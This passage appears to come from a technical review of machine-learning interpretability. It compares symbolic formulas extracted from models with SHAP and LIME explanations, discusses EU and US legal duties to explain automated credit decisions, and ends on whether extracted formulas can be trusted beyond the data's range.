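Rudin would have the hospital use the formula. She argues that a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere, because a perfect one could replace the original model. She concludes that for high-stakes decisions people should build a readable model from the start, and adds that such a model usually loses little accuracy.

Much of the argument depends on that last claim, because a hospital might reasonably accept an imperfect explanation in return for far better diagnoses. Rudin limits the claim mainly to structured data with meaningful inputs, such as tables of medical or financial records. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms she compared differed by at most 1 percent. Interpretable results helped the team find errors in the data, which improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did.

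Her other main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. According to Rudin, a model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, predicts new arrests equally well. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information. With a typing error rate of 1 percent, about 73 percent of the forms contain at least one error. COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. Anyone could see this omission in a short formula, but a judge who doesn't know about it can't allow for it properly.

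The clinical results support Rudin's view of accuracy, at least for small tables. On the obesity data, KAAM, a readable model, was right in 95 percent of cases, compared with 91 percent for a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and 70 percent for logistic regression, a standard readable model. Comparing only logistic regression with the random forest would have suggested that readable models are much less accurate. The comparison with ordinary neural networks is less useful, because the one trained on the heart data identified no positive cases and had probably not trained properly.

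The first part of her argument applies only to explanations meant to copy the whole model, such as a surrogate formula. An exactly computed Shapley value correctly answers a narrow question. It doesn't predict the model's output for other inputs, so it can't be wrong about them. Likewise, the statement "if x1 and x2 are both at least 0.9, the output is at least 0.81" is true of f everywhere and far shorter than a complete description. A partial explanation can therefore be perfectly faithful without making the model redundant.

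Rudin also objects that partial explanations may leave out too much to be useful. Her example is a saliency map that looks almost the same whether it explains why an image shows a husky or why it shows a flute. The functions f and g are a numerical example of the same problem. She suggests calling such explanations "summaries of predictions" or "trends", which would prevent some misunderstandings and has no downside.

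### Replies in defence of partial explanations

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) accepts that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model's reasoning but argues that they can still be useful. Scientists learn from idealized models that are literally false. Patients and colleagues rely on doctors' explanations of their own judgments, even though these explanations often don't match the mental process behind them.

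They also cite experiments. Senoner and colleagues found that radiologists using an AI system identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when they saw saliency maps as well as the system's predictions. With the maps, they were more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. Wang and Yin found that explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its inputs changed.

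Hatherley and colleagues also report experiments with less favorable results. In one, explanations made people more likely to defer to the machine. In another, teams did worse with explanations than without them. Hatherley and colleagues argue that developers can reduce such risks, for instance by making users record their own judgment before they see the system's. So the evidence supports the modest claim that partial explanations help in some tasks and do harm in others.

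This doesn't refute Rudin where a readable model is available. The radiology experiment compared a black box with an explanation to the same black box without one. It didn't test the alternative she proposes, a readable model of similar accuracy. Such a model may not exist for chest X-rays, and there the defence is much stronger. The comparison with doctors also overlooks this alternative. Hatherley and colleagues see no reason to hold machines to a higher standard than people, but a hospital can replace an opaque risk score with a formula, which it can't do with a doctor's brain.

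*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) makes the narrower argument that, in science, local explanations can suggest hypotheses about a model or the phenomenon it describes, which researchers can then test. Researchers may learn something even from a scientifically unsound pattern in a model. They can use surrogate formulas in the same way, for example by checking a proposed force law against new data. A loan applicant can't run that kind of test on an explanation.

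### Formulas under EU law

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on whether a company can meet its duty to explain an automated decision by handing over a formula. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

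Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain data about her equal weight. It also sent her a score that implied very good credit, which contradicted the refusal. An Austrian court appointed an expert, who listed what the company should disclose:

- the personal data it had used
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

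The expert also wanted a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check all this.

The Court of Justice held that CK has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. It ruled that neither the "mere communication of a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm" nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement. But complexity doesn't excuse the company from explaining. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

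The ruling doesn't rule out a short formula, since the Court objected to complex formulas and to sending a formula on its own. A lender could give the refused applicant described above both the formula x1·x2 + x3² and the three changes that would have led to approval. The changes are probably more useful, and a lender could also find them by running a black box many times. So the ruling doesn't require a readable model, although one makes the explanation easier to produce and check.

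A surrogate formula fits the ruling less well, because the procedure "actually applied" is the network's, and the surrogate describes a different one that usually gives similar results. If the two disagree about an applicant, the explanation could be false in the same way CK's was.

Companies may also want to keep a formula secret. The Court ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court also found that an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR.

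Two newer EU laws also deal with explanations. One is the revised Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026. It lets borrowers ask for a clear explanation of an automated credit assessment, including its logic and risks. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) points out that this right covers any assessment that involves automated processing, while the GDPR right covers only decisions based solely on it. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) argues that the similar wording makes the GDPR an important guide to what the directive requires, so the ruling on complex formulas probably matters for the directive too.

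For decisions based on certain high-risk systems, Article 86 of the AI Act, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares with the GDPR, calls for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current local explanation methods could satisfy this. Their mathematical standard may be stricter than a court's, though. The Court of Justice was willing to accept information about what would have changed the result, but they prove that such counterfactual explanations are also uninformative unless one knows something about the model.

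### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US credit law requires something closer to an attribution than a formula. Regulation B, which covers equal access to credit, requires lenders to give specific, principal reasons for a refusal. Telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

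The lender's reasons must accurately describe the factors it actually scored and include every principal one. The lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can list "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short.

The commentary accepts several methods for choosing the reasons. One compares the applicant's score on each factor with the average score of all applicants and picks the largest shortfalls. For an additive formula, these differences are exactly the Shapley values. Another uses the average of applicants who just passed or did slightly better, which changes only the baseline. If the lender in the example had used g, the refused applicant would have been 0.25 below average on x1, 0.24 below on x3 and 0.40 above on x2, so the notice would name x1 and x3.

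This method doesn't apply directly to f, which has no separate scores for x1 and x2. Shapley values provide them by splitting the product equally, and a notice based on them would name x3, x1 and x2. The applicant might then try to raise x2, which would lower the score further because x1 is negative. The notice would therefore mislead the applicant even though it complied with the commentary on this point. The formula would not mislead them, nor would a single sentence about what would have changed the decision.

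In 2022 and 2023 the CFPB issued two circulars about these notices, one specifically about complex algorithms. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The regulation still requires specific reasons, whatever model a lender uses.

Colorado's own rules take effect on 1 January 2027. Banks will have to show customers all the data that an AI system used to deny them a loan and let them correct mistakes, Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*. The rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). A lender can easily list the data a black box used, because it doesn't have to explain how the model combines them. The kind of model matters more when the lender has to give reasons under the federal rule. A lender that scores applicants with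 a formula can name its factors, but one that uses a network and takes its reasons from a surrogate first has to show that the network uses the same factors.

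## Experiments that compare formulas with SHAP and LIME

Nuclear engineering needs models that regulators can check. In *Opening the Black-Box*, Panczyk, Erdem and Radaideh (2025) tested whether formulas exported from KANs could replace ordinary networks in this field. They compared the two kinds of model on eight data sets, on subjects such as fuel temperature, reactor power and boiling water, and used Kernel SHAP to see which inputs each relied on.

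### Formulas for nuclear reactors

For each data set, Panczyk and colleagues tried up to 200 combinations of KAN settings. The R² of the exported formula made up 80 percent of each KAN's score, and the R² of its original curves made up the other 20 percent. They allowed every function in the library and set the preference for simple functions to its minimum, because they valued accuracy over short formulas. They took the settings for the ordinary networks from an earlier study that had searched for good ones.

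They discuss three data sets in detail. The first concerns critical heat flux, the point at which a layer of vapour forms between a hot surface and boiling water and heat transfer drops sharply, and the second concerns the temperature at the centre of a fuel rod. The third has five outputs that describe a small light water reactor, and the table gives the average R² across those outputs.

| Data set | R², formula | R², network | Mean absolute error, formula | Mean absolute error, network |
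|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical heat flux | 0.990 | 0.999 | 87.9 | 22.2 |
| Fuel temperature | 0.996 | 0.953 | 7.2 | 9.1 |
| Light water reactor | 0.906 | 0.878 | higher on all five outputs | lower on all five outputs |

When predicting critical heat flux, the formula has a typical error of 7.1 percent of the true value, compared with 1.5 percent for the network. That is a substantial loss of accuracy for a safety limit, although the R² values look close and Panczyk and colleagues write that the network did only slightly better.

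The formula's advantage on fuel temperature comes mostly from a few cases. The average errors are similar, but the root mean squared error, which gives large mistakes more weight, was 8.8 degrees for the formula and 31.7 for the network. On the light water reactor, the formula has the better average R² only because the network did very badly on one output, with 0.47 against 0.78.

Converting curves to named functions had mixed effects. In the tuning runs, it lowered R² from 0.960 to 0.906 for the light water reactor and from 0.997 to 0.991 for critical heat flux, more than doubling the share of unexplained variance in both cases. For fuel temperature, it raised R² from 0.993 to 0.998.

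Formulas did worst on a data set with 22 outputs, which gave the power in each fuel element of a research reactor. Panczyk and colleagues raised R² from 0.74 to at least 0.97 by splitting the reactor into three regions. Even then, the formula's average error for one element was 45, compared with 7 for the network.

### Did the formulas learn physics?

Panczyk and colleagues conclude that KANs learn "real, physical relations", while ordinary networks are merely statistically accurate. Their main evidence is the SHAP analysis for critical heat flux. Pressure and outlet quality, which measures how much of the water has turned to steam, each had an average absolute SHAP value of nearly 0.06 in the formula, compared with about 0.01 and 0.03 in the network. Because thermodynamics links pressure, outlet quality and inlet temperature, they think a physically sound model should give weight to all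 three.

This doesn't follow. When inputs carry overlapping information, a model can predict well from some of them and have little use for the rest. Suppose again that a fourth input, x4, always equals x3 in the data. Then x3² and 2·x3² − x4² give identical predictions, but at x3 = x4 = 0 their interventional Shapley values differ:

| Model | Score of x3 | Score of x4 |
|---|---|---|
| x3² | −1/3 | 0 |
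| 2·x3² − x4² | −2/3 | 1/3 |

The second model gives weight to both inputs but is no closer to the truth. In the nuclear comparison, the model whose scores were supposedly less physical had a quarter of the other model's error.

The fuel temperature data allow a better test, because Panczyk and colleagues give the equations that generated them. If the fuel's conductivity k is constant, the equations reduce at the centre of the rod to

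T = T_in + q·z/(m·c) + q/(4πk),

where T_in is the inlet temperature, q the heat produced per unit of length, z the height along the rod, m the coolant flow and c the coolant's heat capacity. The exported formula is

T = −4.0045·(A − 0.0122·tan(2.3733q + 8.217) − 0.0231·atan(1.521k − 0.6516) − 1)³ + 0.1707·sign(B) − 3.6878,

with

B = −1.3229·sign(4.904 − 9q) − 0.0077 + 0.1071·exp(−100·(0.38 − L)²).

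A stands for two terms that depend on the rod's length L and the coolant flow. All quantities are scaled from 0 to 1.

Panczyk and colleagues count it as an advantage that the formula uses only four of the seven inputs. One of the three omissions is physically correct, because the rod's radius has no effect on the temperature at the centre. The other two are harder to justify. Inlet temperature adds directly to the result, and heat capacity affects it only through its product with the flow, which is one of the four inputs the formula keeps. Omitting them may reduce accuracy only slightly if they barely varied in the data, but the reason would then be the choice of data rather than the physics.

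The rest of the formula has bigger problems. The exponential term in B cannot change the sign of B, because it is at most 0.1071 and the first term is always 1.3229 or −1.3229. The second part is therefore just a step. When q passes 0.545, the predicted temperature jumps by 0.34, a third of the full range, although the true temperature changes smoothly. The published R² and error imply that the full range is at least 290 degrees, so the jump is about 100 degrees or more.

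In the printed formula, higher conductivity also raises the temperature at the centre of the rod by roughly a third of the range, although it should lower the temperature. A model with these two faults could hardly reach an R² of 0.996, so the printed equation probably differs from the one Panczyk and colleagues tested. Average absolute SHAP values would not have exposed the wrong direction, because they discard the sign. The formula is clearly the better explanation in this respect, because a reader with a calculator can find the fault.

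The formula for critical heat flux has a similar weak point. It contains atanh(1.956P − 0.9857), where P is the scaled pressure, and atanh is undefined for inputs of 1 or more. The formula therefore gives no result once the pressure exceeds the top of the training range by about 1.5 percent of that range. An engineer can find this limit by reading the formula, whereas a network would return a number without warning.

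Better evidence for the claim comes from a data set about how neutrons multiply in a fuel assembly. The KAN's formula omitted three of the eight inputs, all three known to have little effect, and still had an R² above 0.999. This shows that a KAN can discard unimportant inputs, which is useful but much less than learning a physical law.

Panczyk and colleagues also write that the equations don't depend on random seeds, and that the importance of each input is therefore fixed. A given formula's outputs are fixed, but another training run could produce a different formula, because they report small differences between models trained with the same settings and seed.

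### SLIME against LIME

In the nuclear study the formula became the model. SLIME, which Kei Sen Fong and Mehul Motani introduced in 2025, leaves the model in place and fits a formula around one prediction. The name stands for Supralocal Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations. As Tan and colleagues implement it, SLIME works as follows:

1. Find the J real data points nearest to the chosen point x.
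2. Draw artificial points at random around x. By default, their variance is half that of the J neighbours, so J controls how far the explanation reaches.
3. Run the model on both sets of points.
4. Search for a formula s that minimizes

Σ π(z)·(f(z) − s(z))² over the artificial points + M·Σ (f(z) − s(z))² over the real ones.

The weight π shrinks with distance from x, as in LIME, and M determines how much the real points count. Around (1, 1, 0), LIME on raw inputs can only describe the test function f = x1·x2 + x3² by its slopes of 1, 1 and 0. SLIME could find the whole function, which would hold everywhere, or a different formula that fits only near that point.

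Tan and colleagues compared the two methods on eight data sets, six for classification and two for regression. They trained a network on each, picked five points at random, and fitted both explanations at each point. To measure local fidelity, they then drew 500 new points from the same neighbourhood and checked how well each explanation reproduced the network's outputs.

On the two regression data sets, California house prices and concrete strength, SLIME had a higher R² than LIME at all ten points. The median R² was 0.21 for SLIME and −26.5 for LIME. R² was negative at four points for SLIME and nine for LIME, which means that the explanation did worse there than a constant equal to the average output.

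Linearity alone can't explain values such as −74. A constant is itself a linear model, so a line fitted by least squares to points from this neighbourhood would do at most slightly worse than a constant on new points from it. Most of the gap probably comes from running LIME with its default settings, which sort numbers into bins and don't adapt the samples to the small neighbourhood of the test. A fairer comparison would fit a linear model to the same samples that SLIME uses, but Tan and colleagues don't report one.

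SLIME can also choose from a wider range of formulas, including straight lines, so a thorough search should never fit the samples worse than a line does. Some improvement in fidelity is therefore expected, and it matters only if the formula remains readable.

For the classifiers, Tan and colleagues highlight the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the explanation gives the same probabilities as the network. They measured it only at each chosen point. SLIME had the lower divergence at 27 of the 30 points, LIME had the lower divergence at one, and the two methods tied at two.

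A formula can match the network well at one point and poorly nearby. On the Adult income data, SLIME had a divergence of just 0.04 at one point but agreed with the network's decisions on only 32 percent of the neighbourhood, the same share as LIME. Its cross-entropy, which rises sharply with confident mistakes, was 15.9 there, compared with 1.2 for LIME. Averaged over the five Adult points, SLIME's cross-entropy was about five times as high as LIME's, which contradicts the paper's claim that SLIME did better on every measure.

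Some of the formulas are easy to read. At one point in the housing data, SLIME returned

−0.36·x2 + 1.43·x0/x5.

In the data set's usual column order, x0 is the median income of an area, x5 the average number of people per household and x2 the average number of rooms. The formula suggests that prices rise with income per person, but its R² was −0.17, so it describes the network worse than a constant would. The best formula for the housing data has an R² of 0.81. It has four terms and includes 1/(x6 − 2.27·x0), where x6 is latitude. This expression is hard to interpret because it subtracts a multiple of income from latitude.

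With more inputs, the formulas get worse. One for the Adult data gives the probability of a category as

1/(3.08·((20.24·(x58 + x24 + x41 + x51 + x10 + x61) + x9)·(x53 + x23) + 3.10)).

The formula agreed with the network on 95 percent of the neighbourhood, compared with 5 percent for LIME, so it is much more faithful. But a person would still have trouble extracting the main reasons for a decision from it.

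### Symbolic metamodels

In 2019, Alaa and van der Schaar's *Demystifying Black-box Models with Symbolic Metamodels* proposed fitting formulas to black-box models, as an alternative to SHAP and LIME, without an evolutionary search. The formulas use Meijer G-functions, a family of functions defined by an integral with adjustable constants. Different constants give the exponential, the logarithm, the cosine and many other functions. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) points out that gradient descent can adjust these constants because they vary continuously.

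The result is a global surrogate. *Global and Local Interpretation of black-box Machine Learning models* (2021), which applied the method to early COVID-19 data, describes how it trains on the inputs sent to the black box and the outputs that come back. The metamodel has the form

f(x) ≈ Σ gi(xi) + Σ gij(xi·xj),

with one function for each input and one for each product of two inputs. The test function fits this form exactly, with g12(z) = z, g3(z) = z² and the other four functions equal to zero. Alaa and van der Schaar argue that users can derive all common kinds of explanation from such a formula, although these describe the black box only as well as the formula does.

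Reviewers for NeurIPS 2019, which accepted the paper, valued the approach but questioned its limited evaluation and whether the formulas were interpretable. Later work supports the doubt about interpretability. According to *Symbolic Metamodels for Interpreting Black-boxes Using Primitive Functions* (2023), training is very unlikely to find constants that produce a familiar function. The 2023 method therefore builds its formulas from simple functions such as the exponential and returns to an evolutionary search to arrange them.

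The length of the metamodel's formula is another problem. With ten inputs, the formula has ten functions of single inputs and 45 of pairs, or 55 in all. *Learning outside the Black-Box* (Crabbe, Zame and colleagues, 2020) adds that each Meijer G-function also has four whole-number settings, which gradient descent can't adjust. No single choice of these settings covers both exp(−x) and log(1 + x), for example. Trying just five choices for each of the 55 functions would take 5^55 separate fits, or about 3 × 10^38.

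### Symbolic Pursuit

Crabbe and colleagues avoid this by adding one term at a time. Their method, Symbolic Pursuit, produces

f(x) ≈ Σ wk·gk(vk·x),

where vk·x is a weighted sum of the inputs, gk is a Meijer G-function and wk is a weight. (The actual method also rescales each weighted sum and replaces negative values with zero.) It looks for the direction and function that best fit the black box, subtracts the result, and fits the next term to what remains. For each new term it tries five choices of the whole-number settings, and it readjusts the earlier terms as it goes. Like a basic KAN, Symbolic Pursuit has to build the product x1·x2 out of functions of sums.

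Crabbe and colleagues compared Symbolic Pursuit with SHAP and LIME on a linear function of three inputs, each between 0 and 1, with known weights. They treated the weights as the correct explanation at every point, scaled the weights and each method's scores to the same length, and measured the distance between them. Over 100 repetitions, the average squared distance was 0.02 for Symbolic Pursuit and 0.66 for both SHAP and LIME.

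The test is unfair to SHAP because SHAP compares a prediction with the average prediction. When all three inputs equal their averages, the correct Shapley values are all zero, whatever the weights. LIME on raw inputs should recover the weights of a linear function almost perfectly, so its large error probably comes from its settings, such as binning the inputs. The experiment shows that Symbolic Pursuit can recover a linear function, which is an easy task.

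The results on real data are more informative, because Crabbe and colleagues report fidelity and accuracy separately. They trained networks and support vector machines, another kind of opaque model, on five standard data sets, with five random splits of each. These are five of the ten combinations:

| Data and model | R², model against data | R², formula against model | R², formula against data | Terms |
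|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality, network | 0.179 | 0.964 | 0.179 | 1–2 |
| Concrete strength, network | 0.538 | 0.988 | 0.533 | 1–3 |
| Building energy, network | 0.926 | 0.988 | 0.918 | 1–2 |
| Wine quality, support vector machine | 0.331 | 0.904 | 0.301 | 1–2 |
| Concrete strength, support vector machine | 0.676 | 0.971 | 0.623 | 1–5 |

Fidelity is high, with an R² above 0.95 in nine of the ten combinations, and 48 of the 50 formulas have at most three terms. But some of the models had learned very little. The wine network explained only 18 percent of the variation in quality, so a formula that copies it almost perfectly predicts quality just as poorly. The concrete network, which used the software's default settings, reached an R² of 0.54 on data where the KANs in the pruning experiments above reached about 0.9. A model that has captured only the broad trend is easy to approximate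 with two terms. The building energy result is the most convincing because the network was accurate and the formula was short and faithful.

For one wine network, Symbolic Pursuit returned a short formula with two terms, but neither function had a recognizable name. To interpret the formula, Crabbe and colleagues approximated it near one wine by a linear function, which produces the same kind of explanation as LIME. Both methods ranked alcohol, sulphates and pH highest. LIME's top inputs also included free and total sulphur dioxide, while the formula's did not. The study doesn't establish which was right, but varying those two inputs and running the network again would have shown this.

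At the next order of approximation, the formula showed interactions that LIME's line could not, for instance between fixed acidity and alcohol. SHAP's interaction scores can give similar information, but the study didn't compare the formula with them.

### SRNet and a formula for every layer

Luo, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Hidden Semantics in Neural Networks with Symbolic Regression*, went further inside the network with a method called SRNet, which finds a formula for each layer. It describes layer i as

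hi = wi·fi(h(i−1)) + bi.

All units in a layer share one function fi of the previous layer's outputs, and each unit has its own scale and offset. An evolutionary search proposes the functions, and a numerical optimizer fits the scales and offsets. The search favors formulas that match the hidden layers as well as the final output. Substituting each layer's formula into the next then gives a formula for the whole network.

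Luo and colleagues tested SRNet on 12 regression problems and five classification problems. They compared it with LIME and with MAPLE, which also fits local linear models but uses a random forest to choose the relevant training examples. For the classifiers, they sampled points near the network's decision boundary, where imitation is hardest. The table gives the percentage of correct test predictions:

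| Data set | LIME | MAPLE | SRNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 71.3 | 92.1 | 100 |
| AIDS statistics | 90.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Mushrooms | 93.8 | 98.2 | 75.6 |
| Breast cancer | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Cars | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Luo and colleagues write that SRNet was better than both rivals on most of the tasks, but on the test data it beat both only on Adult. It tied with MAPLE on three data sets and lost badly on the mushroom data. They attribute that loss to the mushroom data's 22 inputs, across which 1,000 samples are spread very thinly. This is a serious limitation, since many practical tables have more than 22 columns.

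The formula for Adult depends only on relationship status, race and capital gain. As with Rudin's example of a surrogate based on race, the formula's agreement with the network's decisions is not enough to prove that the network discriminates by race.

One of the regression problems shows how a formula can be accurate enough to look right and still miss part of the function. The data came from 2·sin(x)·cos(y), with both inputs between −1 and 1, and SRNet returned

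1.69·sin(x) − 0.01·y + 0.0021.

The formula has no cosine term. It has in effect replaced cos(y) with a constant, since the average of cos(y) over this range is 0.84, and twice that is 1.68. Either the small network had not learned the effect of y, or the search failed to find it. Because the formula gets the effect of y wrong, it would be a mistake here to use it in place of the true function when looking for faults in the network, as Luo and colleagues suggest.

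Luo and colleagues also tested the explanations on a range five times as wide as that of the training data. LIME stayed closest to the network there, and so explained it more faithfully, but it had to fit many separate models to do so. SRNet's formulas tended towards the true function, which Luo and colleagues consider an advantage.

### Scoring explanations against known equations

In *Interpretability in Symbolic Regression*, Aldeia and de França (2024) built a benchmark from 100 physics equations in the Feynman collection, because the correct explanation is unknown for real data. They generated data from each equation and trained models ranging from linear regression to a neural network, including two symbolic regression methods. They then applied several explanation methods to every model and scored the explanations for quality and robustness.

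SHAP and Partial Effects, which uses a model's derivatives, were the most robust. Integrated Gradients was unstable only for models built from decision trees, whose output changes in steps and has no useful gradient. Aldeia and de França also conclude that symbolic regression can produce accurate models whose explanations are appropriate. Their benchmark treats formulas as models to explain, so it tests how well SHAP works on a formula, not whether people should prefer the formula to SHAP.

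Knowing the true equation doesn't determine a single correct set of feature importance scores, because derivatives and Shapley values measure different things. If a benchmark treated one as correct, the other would be counted as wrong, as happened to SHAP in the linear test of Symbolic Pursuit.

Aldeia and de França warn that a poor explanation can also come from a model that predicts badly. If a network has learned x1·x2 + x3² wrongly, scores that are faithful to the network should differ from those of the true function. A benchmark can separate errors in the model from errors in the explanation method by applying the method to both the true equation and the trained model.

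### Fidelity, accuracy and usefulness

These studies describe different achievements in similar terms, so their results can't be combined into one conclusion about formulas. The table shows what each study measured.

| Study | Role of the formula | Fidelity to another model | Accuracy on data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panczyk and colleagues | replaces the network | not measured | measured |
| Tan and colleagues, SLIME | surrogate near one point | measured | not measured for the formula |
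| Crabbe and colleagues | surrogate for the whole model | measured | measured |
| Luo and colleagues | surrogate for each layer and the whole network | measured | compared with true functions in graphs |
| Aldeia and de França | model to be explained | scored the explanations of each model | measured |

Panczyk, Tan, Crabbe, Luo and their colleagues did not ask anyone to use a formula or a set of scores for a task, so their experiments don't show how useful either is to people. Panczyk and colleagues define a perfectly interpretable model as one whose results a person could reproduce, which any finite formula satisfies in principle. They concede that showing a patient a lengthy equation would not be enough. Crabbe and colleagues also expect some practitioners to find Meijer G-functions uninterpretable. Aldeia and de França note that symbolic regression researchers usually measure interpretability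 by the size of the expression. This doesn't measure whether a reader recognizes the functions or can use them.

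## How far an extracted formula can be trusted

Two users can train the same kind of KAN on the same data and export formulas that look very different. This is harmless if the formulas are mathematically equivalent, but if they are different functions that fit the data equally well, at least one of them is wrong for some inputs.

### Many ways to write one function

A KAN with one hidden layer can compute the x3² in the test function f = x1·x2 + x3² in either layer. One network leaves x3 unchanged in the inner function (the curve into a hidden node) and squares it in the outer function (the curve out of that node). Another squares x3 in the inner function and leaves the result unchanged in the outer one. The two networks give identical outputs, although the inner function is a straight line in the first and a parabola in the second.

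Liu, Chatzi and Lai (2025), in *On the Rate of Convergence of Kolmogorov–Arnold Network Regression Estimators*, examine whether centring removes this freedom. Centring means shifting every inner and outer function so that its average is zero. It stops a user from adding 5 to an inner function and subtracting 5 again inside the outer one. But they prove that other changes still leave the output the same:

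- **Rescaling:** multiply a node's inner functions by any non-zero number and divide by it inside the outer function. For example, 3·x3 followed by h²/9 is still x3², and so is −x3 followed by h².
- **Mixing:** if two nodes pass their sums on unchanged, any centred curve can move from one to the other. One node could compute x3² + sin(5·x3) and the other −sin(5·x3).
- **Bending:** if only one input enters a node, a user can apply any steadily rising or falling function to it and undo this in the outer function. For example, x3³ followed by the square of the cube root is x3² again.

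In the mixing example, a plot of either curve shows a wave that the test function doesn't contain. Formulas for products can mislead in a similar way. The expression (2·x1 + x2/2)²/4 − (2·x1 − x2/2)²/4 equals x1·x2 exactly, but its inner slopes make x1 look four times as important as x2.

Liu, Chatzi and Lai prove uniqueness only for a single node with at least two inputs whose curves are non-constant and an outer function that always rises or always falls. Once the curves are centred and their scale is fixed, only their sign remains undetermined. The test function needs several nodes, a case they leave open. As the data grow, a KAN's predictions can converge on the true function while its curves do not converge, because successive fits may flip between a curve and its negative.

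The same function can be written in more than one way, but this matters less for the finished formula than for the curves inside it. Two ways of writing a function give the same outputs, slopes and Shapley values everywhere, and multiplying out often shows that they are equal. A more serious problem is that different functions, such as x3² and 200·(1 − cos(0.1·x3)), can fit almost equally well, so the formula a KAN exports varies with the training settings. A user can usually tell whether two formulas are the same function by evaluating both far outside the range of the data, where different functions tend to give different outputs.

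### Outside the range of the data

No amount of data from one range can settle what happens beyond it. Gao and colleagues give a simple argument for a single input x. If f fits the training points t1, …, tn, then so does

g(x) = f(x) + c·∏(x − ti)

for every number c, because the product is zero at each training point. Suppose f is x² and the training points are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. With c = 1, the two functions differ by at most 0.11 between −1 and 1. At x = 2, f gives 4 and g gives 26.5.

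A held-out point at 0.8 would rule out this g, but Gao and colleagues give a second version that more data can't rule out if the measurements have any error. They add ε·((x − m)/r)^N, which stays within ε of zero when x is within r of m and grows very fast outside that range. For example, x² + 0.001·x²⁰ stays within 0.001 of x² between −1 and 1, but equals about 1,053 at x = 2.

Preferring short formulas seems to help, since the extracted formulas for dark matter and the Lorenz system did better than their networks on unfamiliar data. But a short formula that fits the available data can still fail outside it. For example, the force of a spring is proportional to its extension only until the metal starts to deform permanently. Measurements of small extensions would give a short, accurate formula but wouldn't show where it fails.

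Domain knowledge can supply constraints on a formula, such as symmetries, units, quantities that must stay positive, and the correct behaviour at extreme values. Gao and colleagues ask that a formula be accurate within the range of the data and consistent with established theory, and they leave the choice among candidates to experts in the field. They also report the range of the data with every formula, but the range of each input doesn't always show whether a point resembles the data. If x4 always equals x3 in the data, a point with x3 = 1 and x4 = −1 can lie within both ranges and still be unlike any point in the data.

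Networks are also unreliable far from the training data, but their errors there are sometimes milder. A ReLU network becomes linear far from the data, whereas a formula with an exponential or a high power can give absurdly large values. The formula's advantage is that a reader can anticipate this behavior from its terms.

### Laws of nature and descriptions of networks

A formula fitted to a network's outputs describes the network, which may have learned something other than the law behind its data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, for example, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted the positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999.

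To find out whether it had learned Newton's law of gravitation, they trained it further to predict the force on each planet. They then gave PySR the predicted forces, the two true masses m1 and m2, and the true distance r. The correct answer is proportional to m1·m2/r². PySR found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems:

| Sample | Extracted law, up to a constant factor | Missing inputs |
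|---|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45)/(1/r + m2) | m1 |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19·m1)) | m2, r |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m1)) | m2, r |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m1) | m2 |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m2))) | m1, r |

The fault seems to lie with the transformer rather than the search. When Vafa and colleagues ran the same search on a model that received the true masses, relative positions and velocities, the search returned the correct law every time.

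They conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The five formulas seem more likely to be poor summaries of one complicated function than laws the transformer had learned, because PySR returns its best formula even when no short formula fits. The force given by the second, third and fifth formulas can't vary by as much as a factor of two, whatever the masses, yet doubling the distance alone divides the true force by four. Either way, the formulas are worthless as physics, but they exposed a failure that the accurate orbits had hidden.

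Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) give the best reply in *From Kepler to Newton*, where they blame the way the transformer received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and represented each bin by a separate symbol, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours, and it did so imperfectly. When Liu, Sanborn and colleagues used linear regression to predict the coordinates from the network's internal representation of the bins, the R² was only 0.86.

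They then trained transformers on simpler simulated orbits, using plain numbers and adding noise to the past positions. What these networks learned depended on how many past positions they could see:

| Past positions | R² for reading off the force | R² for reading off the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

With only two positions, the network has little choice. For short time steps,

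next position ≈ 2·(current position) − (previous position) + (time step)²·acceleration,

so it has to work out the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse and continue the curve, as Kepler might have done. The networks with the longer view also predicted more accurately. A faithful formula for one of them would probably describe ellipses, which is true of planets but isn't Newton's law.

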